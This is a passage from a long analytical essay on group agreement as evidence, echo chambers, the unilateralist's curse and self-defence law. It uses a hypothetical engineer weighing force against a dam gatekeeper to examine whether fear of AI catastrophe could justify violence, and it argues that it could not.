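Agreement inside a group may be weak evidence, because the members may all be repeating one source. Nguyen explains this with an example borrowed from Wittgenstein. Reading a headline in a second copy of the same newspaper should not make anyone more confident in it.

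Statisticians can put a figure on the loss. Suppose *n* people give equally accurate estimates, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* people with independent errors has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent people:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

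Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* credits the formula to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). The effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, however large the group is.

| People in the group | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
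| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

At *r* = 0.5, half of the variance in each engineer's error comes from a shared source, such as the clay model, and averaging can't remove it. Ana's hundred colleagues then count as about two people, which is fewer than ten engineers with a correlation of 0.1 would count as. Correlation can also change a pooled estimate substantially. Averaging Bruno's estimate with those of nine independent engineers who say 60% gives 54%. If the nine have a correlation of 0.5 and Bruno's error is independent of theirs, they should count as 1.8 people, and the average falls to 39%.

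Highly correlated errors are normal even in open professions. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied forecasts that American professionals made between 1968 and 2023. Averaging many forecasters reduced the mean squared error only to about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth, and to about 60% for inflation. By the formula, the crowd was equivalent to about 1.25 independent forecasters for growth and 1.7 for inflation. Economists read the same data, and the same shocks surprise them. A low effective number therefore doesn't show that a group is closed, and sceptics about AI presumably make correlated errors too.

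The formula also requires the correlation between people's errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between their opinions. Broomell and Budescu report correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts' judgements and 0.60 among 13 *Time* magazine staff forecasting advertising sales. Some of that agreement may exist because competent people notice the same facts. For AI catastrophe, nobody can measure the correlation between errors, because there are no outcomes to compare the forecasts with. The formula is still a good reason not to judge an estimate by how many people share it, but we can't use it to calculate how many independent opinions the AI safety community's views are equivalent to.

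Jennifer Lackey argues that agreement can still be evidence when one person relies on another's belief. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* presents her argument using a logic exam in which Anna gives one answer, Beth gives the opposite one and Chad copies Beth. If Chad copies blindly, his agreement adds nothing. But Lackey points out that a rational person checks an answer or its source before relying on it. If Chad did this, he might have found a problem, so his agreement is some evidence that there wasn't one.

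Suppose Beth answers yes-or-no questions correctly 83% of the time, and Chad checks her answers, catching half of her mistakes and never rejecting a correct answer. When they agree, they are 91% likely to be right. If Chad had worked alone and been as reliable as Beth, that figure would be 96%. So Lackey is correct that a dependent opinion can count, though here it counts for less than an independent one.

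Barnett explains that a further opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions you already had. In his example, millions of people determine a chicken's sex by the same method, which is 90% reliable and which nobody ever misapplies. Their unanimous verdict is still only 90% likely to be right, even if they have never met. Agreement from someone who checks another person's work does count, because the checker might have disagreed.

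The same test applies to groups that choose their members. Nguyen imagines a believer in the Paleo diet who picks advisers because they favour the diet and is impressed that they all recommend it. The selection guaranteed their agreement, even if each adviser reached that opinion alone. If Ana's institute dismisses anyone who doubts the clay model, the agreement of those who remain adds almost no evidence for it. Its engineers' failure to break the model is real evidence if they have spent years trying and can publish what they find.

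### Whether a belief formed in an echo chamber can be reasonable

Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, argues that people can enter an echo chamber without reasoning badly at any point:

1. Nobody can investigate everything alone, so everyone needs advisers.
2. A person has to choose them by what she already believes. If her beliefs rest on decent evidence, people who share them seem more likely to be reliable than people who don't.
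3. When her advisers agree with her, she should become more confident.
4. People who disagree with her on one question after another start to look reliably wrong, so their opposition becomes a slight reason to think that she is right.
5. She may therefore end up with extreme opinions and a closed circle, although each step was sensible.

Begby adds that where opponents spread misinformation, a closed circle may be a person's best protection.

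The third step is the weak one. If she chose her advisers because they agreed with her, their agreement partly results from her choice, as with the Paleo diet, and she should discount it. On the rival view, whether her belief is reasonable depends both on how she came to trust her sources and on how well she reasons from what they tell her.

Lackey cares instead about whether the sources are reliable. She thinks someone who reads only a reputable climate scientist has nothing to gain from also reading a climate change denier. *What's so bad about echo chambers?* (2023) replies that even an accurate echo chamber harms its members, because they don't develop reasons that can withstand a challenge. That matters especially for a defender, because if Ana is right but has never considered Bruno's objections, she can't explain to the gatekeeper why they fail.

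Nguyen tests the blameless view on a teenager raised in an echo chamber. The teenager's parents, relatives and teachers all belong to it, so the teenager completely distrusts outsiders by the time they meet. Even a diligent teenager who seeks out new sources and investigates supposed experts has to judge them using beliefs the group supplied, and it is hard to blame someone for that. But a person who had met the outside sources first would probably have rejected the group, and the order in which evidence arrives shouldn't determine what it supports.

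Nguyen suggests that to escape, the teenager would have to set aside the old beliefs and start again with tentative trust in everyone. Derek Black, whose father raised him to be a neo-Nazi leader, did something like this. It took years and began after Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish fellow student, invited him to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust. Few people would attempt this unprompted, since a member of an echo chamber has no obvious reason to think anything is wrong.

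An engineer who trained elsewhere might join Ana's institute at 35 and stop reading work from outside it. Nguyen thinks people who give up a wide range of sources for comfort or a sense of belonging are usually at fault. If the engineer joined for those reasons, her trust is as poorly supported as the teenager's, and she has less excuse because she had other sources and gave them up. But if she joined because the institute had correctly predicted several landslides, her trust has better support than the teenager's, because she checked her sources against something they didn't control.

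Begby is persuasive about blame, but the target also has a stake in whether the harm is permissible. Suppose the teenager grows up and injures a harmless gatekeeper. His upbringing may excuse him, but it can't make the injury permissible. If it could, parents could remove a stranger's protection against violence by what they taught their children. That would be like letting a private tip to Dignitary take away Alishan's rights. The teenager's upbringing doesn't justify the injury even on the evidence-relative standard, because he has heard what the outside engineers say, and his only grounds for ignoring them come from the group whose reliability they dispute.

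### What is known about opinion on AI

Some critics call the AI safety community insular, and there is evidence that its members come through a few connected channels. People in effective altruism recommended the worried participants in the 2023 collaboration, and Field found most of the safety researchers in his study through one fellowship. Nearly all of those researchers denied that the risks are overstated, but people who disagree have little reason to apply for such a fellowship. Their agreement was therefore predictable and, by Barnett's test, adds little evidence about the risks.

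Selection of this kind is not enough to make a group an echo chamber, which also requires unwarranted distrust of outsiders. The worried participants in the collaboration understood the sceptics' case well, which is evidence against an echo chamber, although people who volunteer to argue with their opponents for eight weeks may not be typical. Field's results look more like a bubble on each side, because each side tended to know less about the other's speciality.

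Estimates of doom vary widely within the community, and METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low. Membership doesn't seem to determine a person's estimate, though it may make very low estimates rare.

The best evidence that the worry isn't just a product of the community comes from people outside it. Hinton and Bengio made their reputations in mainstream AI research long before they warned of catastrophe. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for the same line of work, dismisses the danger, so their background didn't make their warnings predictable. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in general, and their median estimate was usually 5%. That is a quarter of the worried group's final figure in the 2023 collaboration and about 40 times the sceptics', although the questions differed.

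These outsiders aren't fully independent, since many will have met the community's arguments in books or the news. Most of the people AI Impacts contacted also didn't reply. The answers support taking the danger seriously, but they give much less support to the very high estimates some people inside the community hold.

Another charge, from López de Mántaras, is that the industry promotes the extinction story as marketing. This doesn't explain warnings like Coxon's, and someone who has decided that all warnings are marketing can dismiss the next one without reading it. People can dismiss reassurance in the same way if they have decided that every reassuring expert is protecting a salary.

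Field's survey gives a rough test of whether money makes people sceptical. If it did, industry researchers should be much less worried than academics. They were only slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated, and were slightly less confident that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI. The survey is too small for these differences to prove much, and many academics may have industry funding or hope for industry jobs. Still, salaries don't appear to be the main source of scepticism.

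Professional loyalty is harder to test. People have a motive to think AI is safe if they build it for a living, or dangerous if they warn about it for a living. No survey described here separates people who hold a belief because of their job from people who chose the job because of the belief.

### Telling a minority from a closed group

A small group that disagrees with most experts may be ahead of them or cut off from them, and its members' confidence doesn't show which. Their record of predictions is more informative if they published the predictions in advance, their critics expected something different, and they count their misses. People who expected rapid AI progress have a good record, which counts in their favour, but only about progress.

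Critics can also judge how a group treats their arguments. Members who have engaged fairly can state an objection in terms the critic accepts, answer its substance and not just question the critic's motives, and say what evidence would change their minds. Both sides in the 2023 collaboration did much of this but still disagreed. Fair engagement shows that a disagreement isn't simply the result of isolation, but it doesn't show who is right.

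Finding out what happens to members who change their minds helps an outsider judge a community's estimates. If someone at Ana's institute can lower her estimate to 5% and keep her job and her friends, the estimates of those who stay at 60% are stronger evidence. An outsider can also trace the estimates to their origins. If all hundred depend on one model of wet clay, testing that model is more useful than asking another engineer.

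Outsiders have to do at least some of these checks, because members would judge the results using the beliefs being tested. Ana and Bruno could each nominate engineers from other institutes and let a joint panel examine the clay model while the reservoir is still low. If Ana refuses because she thinks no outsider can be trusted, the gatekeeper can fairly count her hundred supporters as one opinion.

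## When many people could act and only one needs to

Twenty engineers who trained in different places and make independent mistakes give better evidence about a slope than a hundred colleagues who share one model. But they can also endanger the gatekeeper. Suppose the slope is sound, and each of the twenty has only a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that somebody must injure him to stop the filling. If they all act on their own conclusions, the chance that at least one attacks him is 64%.

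*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how, when several people with the same aim can each bring about an outcome alone, whoever most overestimates its value decides for everyone. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, did so, thinking that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

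### How the model works

The *unilateralist's curse* resembles the *winner's curse* in auctions. Even if the bidders' estimates are right on average, the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues' model has five steps:

1. *N* people can each undertake an initiative, such as injuring the gatekeeper. Its true value, *V*, takes account of all the good and harm it would do, but nobody knows what *V* is.
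2. Each person's estimate is *V* + *d*, where *d* is a random error. The errors are independent, and in the basic case they average zero.
3. Each person acts if their own estimate is above zero.
4. If *V* is negative, a person acts wrongly when their error is greater than −*V*. The probability of this is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no greater than *x*.
5. Everyone holds back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so someone acts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

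Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the initiative's true value is −1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of thinking it worthwhile. The chance that someone acts is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

The last step also works with any other error rate:

| Each person's chance of wrongly deciding to act | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
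|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

To keep the gatekeeper's risk to 5% with 100 engineers, each engineer would have to make this mistake less than once in about 2,000 times. Each could truthfully say that she had exposed him to very little risk, but he faces their combined risk. If their errors were correlated, it would be less likely that anyone attacks him, but more likely that several people are wrong at once.

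Requiring accomplices doesn't remove the problem. If stopping the gatekeeper took three people, and each of 100 engineers had a 5% chance of wrongly favouring it, there would be an 88% chance that at least three were willing to take part.

The unilateralist's curse does no harm when force is warranted, because a larger group then only makes it more likely that someone will act. But someone having acted is very poor evidence that force was warranted. If 100 people judge independently and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to act, someone will almost certainly act even when force is unwarranted.

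### What other people's inaction means

Unlike conciliation, which starts when Ana learns that Bruno disagrees with her, the curse can arise even if she has never heard another opinion. Suppose she and four other engineers have each privately considered whether to use force. Each is right 75% of the time, and there is a 50% chance beforehand that force is warranted. Ana concludes that it is, so 75% confidence seems justified.

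But her decision matters only if none of the others acts. If each of the other four would have acted on reaching her conclusion, their inaction means that they all reached the opposite one. Her odds then fall from 3 to 1 in favour of force to 27 to 1 against it, or a probability of about 4% in favour.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* uses this reasoning to argue that the curse afflicts only people who naively follow their own judgement. There is a complication, however. If the others reason as Ana does, they may hold back whatever they privately think, so their inaction tells her much less. In one solution from game theory, each person who favours the initiative acts only some of the time. With 15 people who are each right 75% of the time, and who consider both kinds of mistake equally bad, that is about 15% of the time. The group's error rates are then:

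| How the 15 people decide | Someone acts when nobody should | Nobody acts when someone should |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own judgement | 99% | almost 0% |
| Each adjusts without consulting the others | 43% | 18% |
| They hold a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Careful reasoning in private more than halves the first error, but a vote almost eliminates both.

In practice, people usually adjust too little. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors, judges and elected policymakers. In one of the games, which Baldava describes in *Unilateralist*, a reward is in one of two boxes, and each player gets a private clue that is between 51% and 100% reliable. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on box B. Participants generally imposed their choice too often, although some held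 back for fear of being solely responsible for a bad result. That fear reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The experiments didn't test choices about whether to injure someone, where the fear might be stronger still.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* for people acting for the common good. Each of them should become less likely to act alone, enough that the unilateralist's curse would disappear if everyone did the same. They suggest three ways to comply.

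One remedy is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, gives the example of ten organisations that each have a 10% chance of misjudging a difficult proposal. The chance that none of them wrongly goes ahead is 35%. If criticism from colleagues and outsiders cut each organisation's error rate to 3%, that chance would rise to 74%. Discussion therefore helps a great deal, but a substantial risk remains, and people often still disagree after sharing everything they know.

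Another option is to adjust for the selection effect by requiring a higher estimate before acting. If true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold is 1. This requires no communication, but each person has to guess how many others could act. The essay on digital minds adds that whoever acts first has probably acted too early. If Ana is ready to use force weeks before any other alarmed engineer, she has a reason to doubt her deadline as well as her estimate of the danger.

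The third is to leave the decision to a group or an institution. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". Ana may keep her 60% estimate, as the steadfast view might allow, but she doesn't act on it alone. She could obey existing laws, promote a majority vote and accept the result, or act only if she thinks a majority would support her. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they agreed on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference in 1975. In the debate over AI, *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* reports that most prominent people worried about extinction condemn all violence except the state's enforcement of the law, which also leaves the decision to an institution.

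Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act can be skewed, because people who judged an initiative harmful may never have developed the ability to carry it out. A vote among people who had already prepared to attack the gatekeeper would be skewed in this way. It would also exclude the villagers and the gatekeeper, who have the most to lose.

Consulting a few like-minded friends could even make things worse. El Zein and Bahrami argue in *Shared responsibility in collective decisions* that deciding as a group reduces each member's exposure to regret and punishment. If so, a small group may weaken the fear of sole responsibility that sometimes restrains individuals, without adding any independent judgement.

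### Objections to deference

Many people in history seem to have been right to ignore the majority. Bostrom and colleagues themselves cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, and argues that society already punishes dissent enough without another principle against it.

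Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. These replies don't fully answer the objection. Tubman helped people escape from slavery, and the laws that would have stopped her were part of the injustice. Deferring to an institution is a poor safeguard when the institution is the wrongdoer or excludes the victims.

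Even so, most of these examples give little support to defensive violence. Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, and Ellsberg published documents at great risk to himself. Petrov, a Soviet officer, faced a contested threat in 1983 when a warning system reported incoming American missiles. He acted independently by judging it a false alarm and refusing to treat the threat as real.

Deference can also entrench a shared mistake if most people rely on the same source. Bostrom and colleagues accept that voting corrects bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* advises people to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Under that advice, Ana would keep looking for errors in the accepted model of the slope, but thinking she had found one would not permit her to injure anyone.

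Groups can also be too cautious, and refusing to act can be as unilateral as acting. If 20 officials had to agree to an evacuation, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one would block it would again be 64%. Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can likewise block a resolution alone. The principle of conformity covers such blocking too, so it doesn't support giving everyone a veto. The principle also applies to Ana if she describes her attack as merely stopping the filling, because she would be blocking a project that many others had approved.

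But refusing to take part is different from injuring someone. If the gatekeeper resigns because he trusts Ana, he may delay the project, but he doesn't violate anyone's right not to be injured. If the managers can replace him, his resignation doesn't block the project.

### Developers who go ahead alone

The same argument applies to developers of dangerous technology. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, thinks existing institutions usually keep the curse under control. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug can pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials are designed to detect them. Armstrong makes exceptions for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and says future AI falls under all three.

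Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a catastrophic system safe to release. The chance that at least one releases it is 41%. Everyone else's safety depends on the most optimistic company, just as the gatekeeper's safety depends on the most alarmed engineer.

Companies often argue that stopping alone would achieve nothing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes developers who want to slow down, or claim to, but expect their competitors to overtake them if they do. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* adds that a careful company would lose its influence over policy if it dropped out.

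That problem is a race as well as a curse, because each company also wants to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) concludes that the size of a shared disaster does not affect the decision to race. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a company and losing is worth nothing. Whoever deploys first has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs every company 1,000. If a rival is certain to deploy when the company waits, going first is worth −120 (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000) and waiting is worth −200 (−0.2 × 1,000). Making the disaster ten times worse lowers both figures by the same amount, so going first is still better by 80, although all the companies would be better off if none deployed.

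The result depends on a winner-takes-all prize and on a rival who won't stop. Tan notes that in an earlier model, restraint can be stable before a race begins if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also attributes most of the extra speed in its main case to the contest for the prize. In its calibrated cases, total risk rises as more companies join.

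A company should support a rule that would bind its competitors too, even if it is right that stopping alone would be useless. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI companies have warned of the danger for years while their business became enormously lucrative. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* describes OpenAI's chief executive calling for change through the democratic process, although the company had lobbied against a California bill to regulate AI. Resisting common rules weakens a company's case for telling others to defer to them.

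The company's failure to defer doesn't entitle anyone to attack its staff, however. An attack would be another unilateral decision, and the other companies could carry on. The objection to one optimistic company risking everyone's lives also applies to one alarmed person deciding alone who gets hurt.

### When the argument lapses

The curse applies only when several people could act and have had a chance to judge. In the Paralysis Case, only you have heard your enemy's confession and found his diary, so other people's inaction is no evidence that you have misjudged him. Inaction is also weak evidence of a mistake if the others agree with you but are afraid or indifferent. Ana can claim one of these exceptions only if she has tried to share her evidence or has good reason to think that the other engineers agree with her.

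The argument also doesn't apply in a sudden emergency. When a man with a knife climbs through a child's window, nobody else has assessed the danger and the mother has no time to consult anyone. But if twenty engineers have studied a slope for months without acting, their inaction is still some evidence against acting on the last day. Even if Ana no longer has time to consult them, she can adjust her own judgement to account for it.

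Acting alone is much less worrying when the harm is small and reversible, or when it falls on the person who acts. Ana doesn't need a majority's permission to publish her calculations or resign in protest. Someone inside an AI company who has secret evidence of danger comes closer to the exception than an outsider who has read the same warnings as thousands of others. But secrecy is a reason to get the evidence to people who can check it, and then the insider is no longer the only person able to judge it.

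## Honest belief and reasonable belief in criminal law

If Ana injured the gatekeeper, she would probably have to explain herself to a jury. The jurors couldn't find out whether the slope would have failed, so they would have to consider what she believed. In most American states, they would also ask whether a reasonable person could have believed the same thing, but an English jury could acquit her even if her belief was unreasonable.

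### Honest mistakes in England

Self-defence in English law has two parts, which the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Officer W80) v Director General* (2023) calls the trigger and the response. The trigger is what the defendant genuinely believed was happening. The response is the force she used, which must be reasonable in the circumstances as she believed them to be. The same rules cover the defence of other people. Once a defendant raises the issue, the prosecution must disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt.

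The leading case on mistaken belief in the need for force is *Williams (Gladstone)*, from the early 1980s. Williams saw a man apparently attacking a youth and used force to help the youth. The youth had just committed a robbery, and the man was trying to stop him escaping. The trial judge told the jury that Williams's mistake could help him only if it was reasonable, and the jury convicted him. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. Its 2018 judgment in *Taj v The Crown* quotes Lord Lane's explanation that if a defendant really held a belief, its unreasonableness is "neither here nor there".

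In *Beckford* (1988), an appeal from Jamaica, the Privy Council applied the same rule to murder. It reasoned that crimes of violence require an intent to act unlawfully, and that someone who believes in facts that would justify self-defence has no such intent. The judges took this reasoning from *Morgan*, a 1970s case in which the House of Lords held that an honest belief in consent, however unreasonable, was a defence to rape. Parliament abolished the *Morgan* rule for rape in 2003, but it wrote the honest-belief rule for self-defence into section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, which is still in force.

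Under section 76, the unreasonableness of a belief counts only as evidence that the defendant did not hold it. Ana's calculations and earlier warnings would be good evidence that she believed what she said, so she would probably satisfy the trigger.

Ana would find it harder to justify her response. Force is unreasonable if it was disproportionate in the circumstances as the defendant believed them to be, although householders have more latitude against intruders. Under section 76, juries must take into account that a defender may not be able to "weigh to a nicety" how much force she needs, and that doing only what she honestly and instinctively thought necessary is strong evidence that she acted reasonably. Ana had months to think, so neither allowance would help her much. The jury would want to know why she broke a man's arm when she could have gone to court.

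### Delusions, drink and drugs

The Court of Appeal's *SO v The Crown* (2013), usually cited as *Oye*, concerned a man who had attacked police officers because he thought they were agents of evil spirits. Two psychiatrists agreed that he had been insane at the time, and the prosecution accepted that his belief was genuine. His lawyer argued that the jury had to judge his violence by the world as he saw it, which would mean acquitting him.

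The court agreed that a delusion can satisfy the trigger, but held that an insane person can't set the standard for a reasonable response. Otherwise the most deluded defendants would be the most likely to go free, and no court could order them into hospital. The court replaced his convictions with verdicts of not guilty by reason of insanity, which allow such orders.

Section 76 also prevents defendants from relying on mistakes caused by voluntary intoxication. In January 2016, Simon Taj came across an electrician, Mohammed Awain, whose car had broken down in central London. Taj saw smoke and wires in the car and became convinced that Awain was a terrorist. He called the police, who inspected the scene and quickly concluded that the car had just broken down. Taj drove away but kept thinking about a bomb, then came back and seriously injured Awain. At Taj's trial for attempted murder, the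 prosecution never disputed that he sincerely believed Awain was a terrorist.

Nothing showed that Taj was drunk or drugged at the time, but psychiatrists agreed that he had a psychosis caused by drink or drugs. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction, holding that the intoxication rule covers the immediate after-effects of drink and drugs but not long-term mental illness. *Dangerous and Delusional*, an article about the case, points out that a person can be to blame for having a delusion. Taj knew that alcohol and cocaine could make him paranoid. English law has no similar rule for someone who became credulous by refusing to listen to anyone outside his own group.

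The court added that Taj would have lost anyway, because no jury could have found his response reasonable. Awain was unarmed and did nothing to suggest otherwise, and the police had checked him and reassured Taj. This makes *Taj* the closest of these cases to a contested threat, since the police were qualified to assess the same car and disagreed with him. But the court's reasoning is open to question, because if Taj's belief had been true, the police would have missed a bomb, and using force to keep the bomber away from it might have been reasonable. The court seems to have judged his response partly by the real facts, although section 76 requires courts to use the circumstances as the defendant believed them to be.

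### What an acquittal leaves open

An English acquittal doesn't settle whether the defender wronged anyone. In *Ashley* (2008), a civil claim over a man whom a police officer had shot dead, the House of Lords compared three rules:

- A defender can rely on any honest belief that she needed to act.
- A defender can rely on an honest but mistaken belief only if the mistake was reasonable.
- A defender must show that there really was an imminent risk of attack.

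The rules correspond roughly to the belief-relative, evidence-relative and fact-relative standards. The Lords kept honest belief for criminal trials and required reasonable belief in civil claims. Lord Scott explained that criminal courts decide whom to punish, and people generally shouldn't be punished for honest mistakes. Civil courts have to balance one person's right to protect himself against another's right not to be hurt, and he said that letting an unreasonable mistake override the victim's right would be "a wholly unacceptable striking of the balance". An English jury could therefore acquit Ana, and a civil court could still order her to compensate the gatekeeper.

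Lawyers, like philosophers, distinguish *justification* from *excuse*. This matters to the target, because people may generally resist an attacker who is excused but not one who is justified. On Lord Scott's account, acquitting someone who made an unreasonable mistake is more like excusing her, since the victim keeps his right. But legal language often blurs the distinction. New York's statute uses "justification" even for reasonable mistakes, and an English inquiry can call a killing lawful because of what the killer honestly believed.

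In December 2015, police had intelligence that armed men in a car planned to free two prisoners. A police officer known as W80 shot one of the men, Jermaine Baker, believing that he was reaching for a gun. Baker had no gun in his bag, but there was an imitation one in the back of the car. Prosecutors brought no charges, but the police watchdog wanted a misconduct hearing. It argued that W80's belief was honest but unreasonable, partly because recordings showed that some officers had told Baker to put his hands up. In 2023, the Supreme Court agreed with the watchdog that the civil test applied to police discipline, so an officer could lose his job over an honest but unreasonable mistake.

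That is no longer the rule. Godwin and Fulford (2025), in *Recommendations by Tim Godwin and Adrian Fulford to the Lord Chancellor*, advised the government to return to honest belief, largely because they thought the Supreme Court's ruling was discouraging officers from volunteering for armed roles. They cite police figures showing a loss of 583 armed officers, or 8.8%, since April 2019, but the decline began four years before the ruling, and they accept that it has several causes. Research described in the University of Bristol's *The Legal Test for Use of Force in Police Misconduct Proceedings* favoured keeping the existing standard, with civil law as a guide. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records a proposal in the House of Lords to write the reasonable-mistake rule into the regulations.

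The government followed Godwin and Fulford. According to Weightmans' *Police misconduct and use of force*, the standard in force since 30 June 2026 says that officers use force only when "they honestly believe this to be necessary". The civil test still applies in law to allegations that came to light before that date. But the IOPC's *Policy on applying the amended use of force standard of professional behaviour* (2026) says that the IOPC will drop proceedings against officers who would pass the new test, barring exceptional cases. *Ashley* still governs claims for damages.

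European human rights law does not require England to adopt a stricter test than honest belief. The right to life permits lethal force on a mistaken belief if the belief was honest and the person had "good reasons" for it. *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016) concerned Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police killed in July 2005 after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation by 13 votes to four. It said that it assesses the reasons for a belief from the viewpoint of the person who used force, and treats reasonableness as evidence of honesty. It had never found a violation merely because an honest belief lacked good reasons.

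*Taking Life and Liberty Seriously* criticises the ruling for entrenching a weakened form of the state's duty not to take life. The judges worried about placing an unrealistic burden on police who must react in the heat of the moment. That concern is a poor reason to give the same latitude to a private person who has had months to check her theory.

### Reasonable belief in the United States

In December 1984, Bernhard Goetz shot and wounded four youths on the New York subway after one or two of them approached him and asked for five dollars. He told police he was certain none of them had a gun, but he was afraid they would maim him. He had been injured in a mugging a few years earlier.

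New York allows deadly force if the defender "reasonably believes" that someone is about to use deadly force or is committing certain crimes, including robbery. Two lower courts took this to mean that the belief only had to seem reasonable to the defendant, Goetz, and dismissed the most serious charges against him. The New York Court of Appeals reinstated them in *People v Goetz* (1986), holding that a purely personal test would let citizens "set their own standards for the permissible use of force". Jurors could consider Goetz's past experiences and what he knew about the youths, but they had to ask whether a reasonable person in his situation could have shared his belief. A later New York case, *People v Damanski*, confirmed that the defence has both a subjective and an objective part.

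How strictly the reasonableness test is applied depends on the jury. In 1987, a jury acquitted Goetz of all the shootings and convicted him only of a weapons offence. In 1996, a civil jury ordered him to pay $43 million to Darryl Cabey, whom he had paralysed.

In New York, someone who kills because of an honest but unreasonable belief has no self-defence claim, even against a murder charge. The New York Court of Appeals explains that section 3.04 of the Model Penal Code, an influential set of draft laws from the American Law Institute, requires only that the defender believe deadly force is necessary. But under section 3.09, if she formed a mistaken belief recklessly or negligently, a court can still convict her of a crime that requires only recklessness or negligence.

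Suppose Ana killed the gatekeeper after reading Bruno's report and knowingly ignoring a serious chance that he was right. Under the code, she would have a defence to murder but could be guilty of manslaughter. If she had carelessly failed to see that she might be wrong, the crime would be negligent homicide.

Other states reach a similar result through *imperfect self-defence*, which reduces murder to a lesser crime. In Kansas, a person who kills because of an honest but unreasonable belief that the circumstances justified deadly force is guilty of voluntary manslaughter. The table gives the usual results when a person kills because of a mistaken belief that, if true, would have made the force lawful.

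| Rule | Honest and reasonable mistake | Honest but unreasonable mistake |
|---|---|---|
| English criminal law | Acquittal | Acquittal |
| English civil law | No damages | Damages |
| New York criminal law | Acquittal | No defence, even to murder |
| Model Penal Code | Acquittal | Manslaughter or negligent homicide |
| Kansas criminal law | Acquittal | Voluntary manslaughter |

### Whether blame should follow the defender's mind

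The argument for honest belief starts from what a defendant chose to do:

1. People deserve punishment for serious crimes only if they chose to do wrong.
2. Someone who sincerely thinks she is stopping a murderer has not chosen to kill an innocent person.
3. If her belief was careless, she is at fault for being careless.
4. So convicting her of murder would punish her for a choice she never made.

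This is a good argument against New York's rule, which can treat a careless defender like a deliberate murderer. The argument doesn't show that she should go free, because she is still at fault under its third step.

The argument for requiring reasonable belief starts with the person harmed, who can't control what the defender believes. If any sincere belief is enough, people have less reason to check their fears before acting on them. Bolinger's signalling norm would give the person harmed more protection, because it also depends on how that person behaved.

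A reasonableness test can punish people for being unable to reason any better. A frightened person of limited intelligence may do her best and still fall short of what a jury expects. New York reduces this unfairness by letting jurors consider the defendant's situation. But if they made allowances for every weakness, only the test of honest belief would remain.

The Model Penal Code addresses both concerns better than an all-or-nothing rule. It bases the conviction on the defender's actual fault and gives her a reason to be careful before she harms anyone. English law protects the gatekeeper mainly by letting him sue Ana, which doesn't help him if she has no money.

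### Two killings by people who were sure

In Florida in 1994, Paul Hill, a former minister, killed the abortion doctor John Britton and Britton's volunteer escort, James Barrett. Hill had already circulated a statement that people could defend an unborn child with any force they could legitimately use to defend a born one. The judges in his federal and state trials refused to let him argue that the killings were justified. Florida executed him in 2003.

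In 2009, Scott Roeder killed George Tiller, a doctor in Wichita, Kansas, who performed late-term abortions. Roeder testified that abortion was murder and that someone had to act because "the legal process had been exhausted". A jury had recently acquitted Tiller of 19 misdemeanours concerning abortion procedures. Roeder asked the court to instruct the jury on defence of others and necessity, either of which would have led to acquittal if the jury accepted it. Failing that, he asked for an instruction on imperfect defence of others, which would have reduced the crime to manslaughter.

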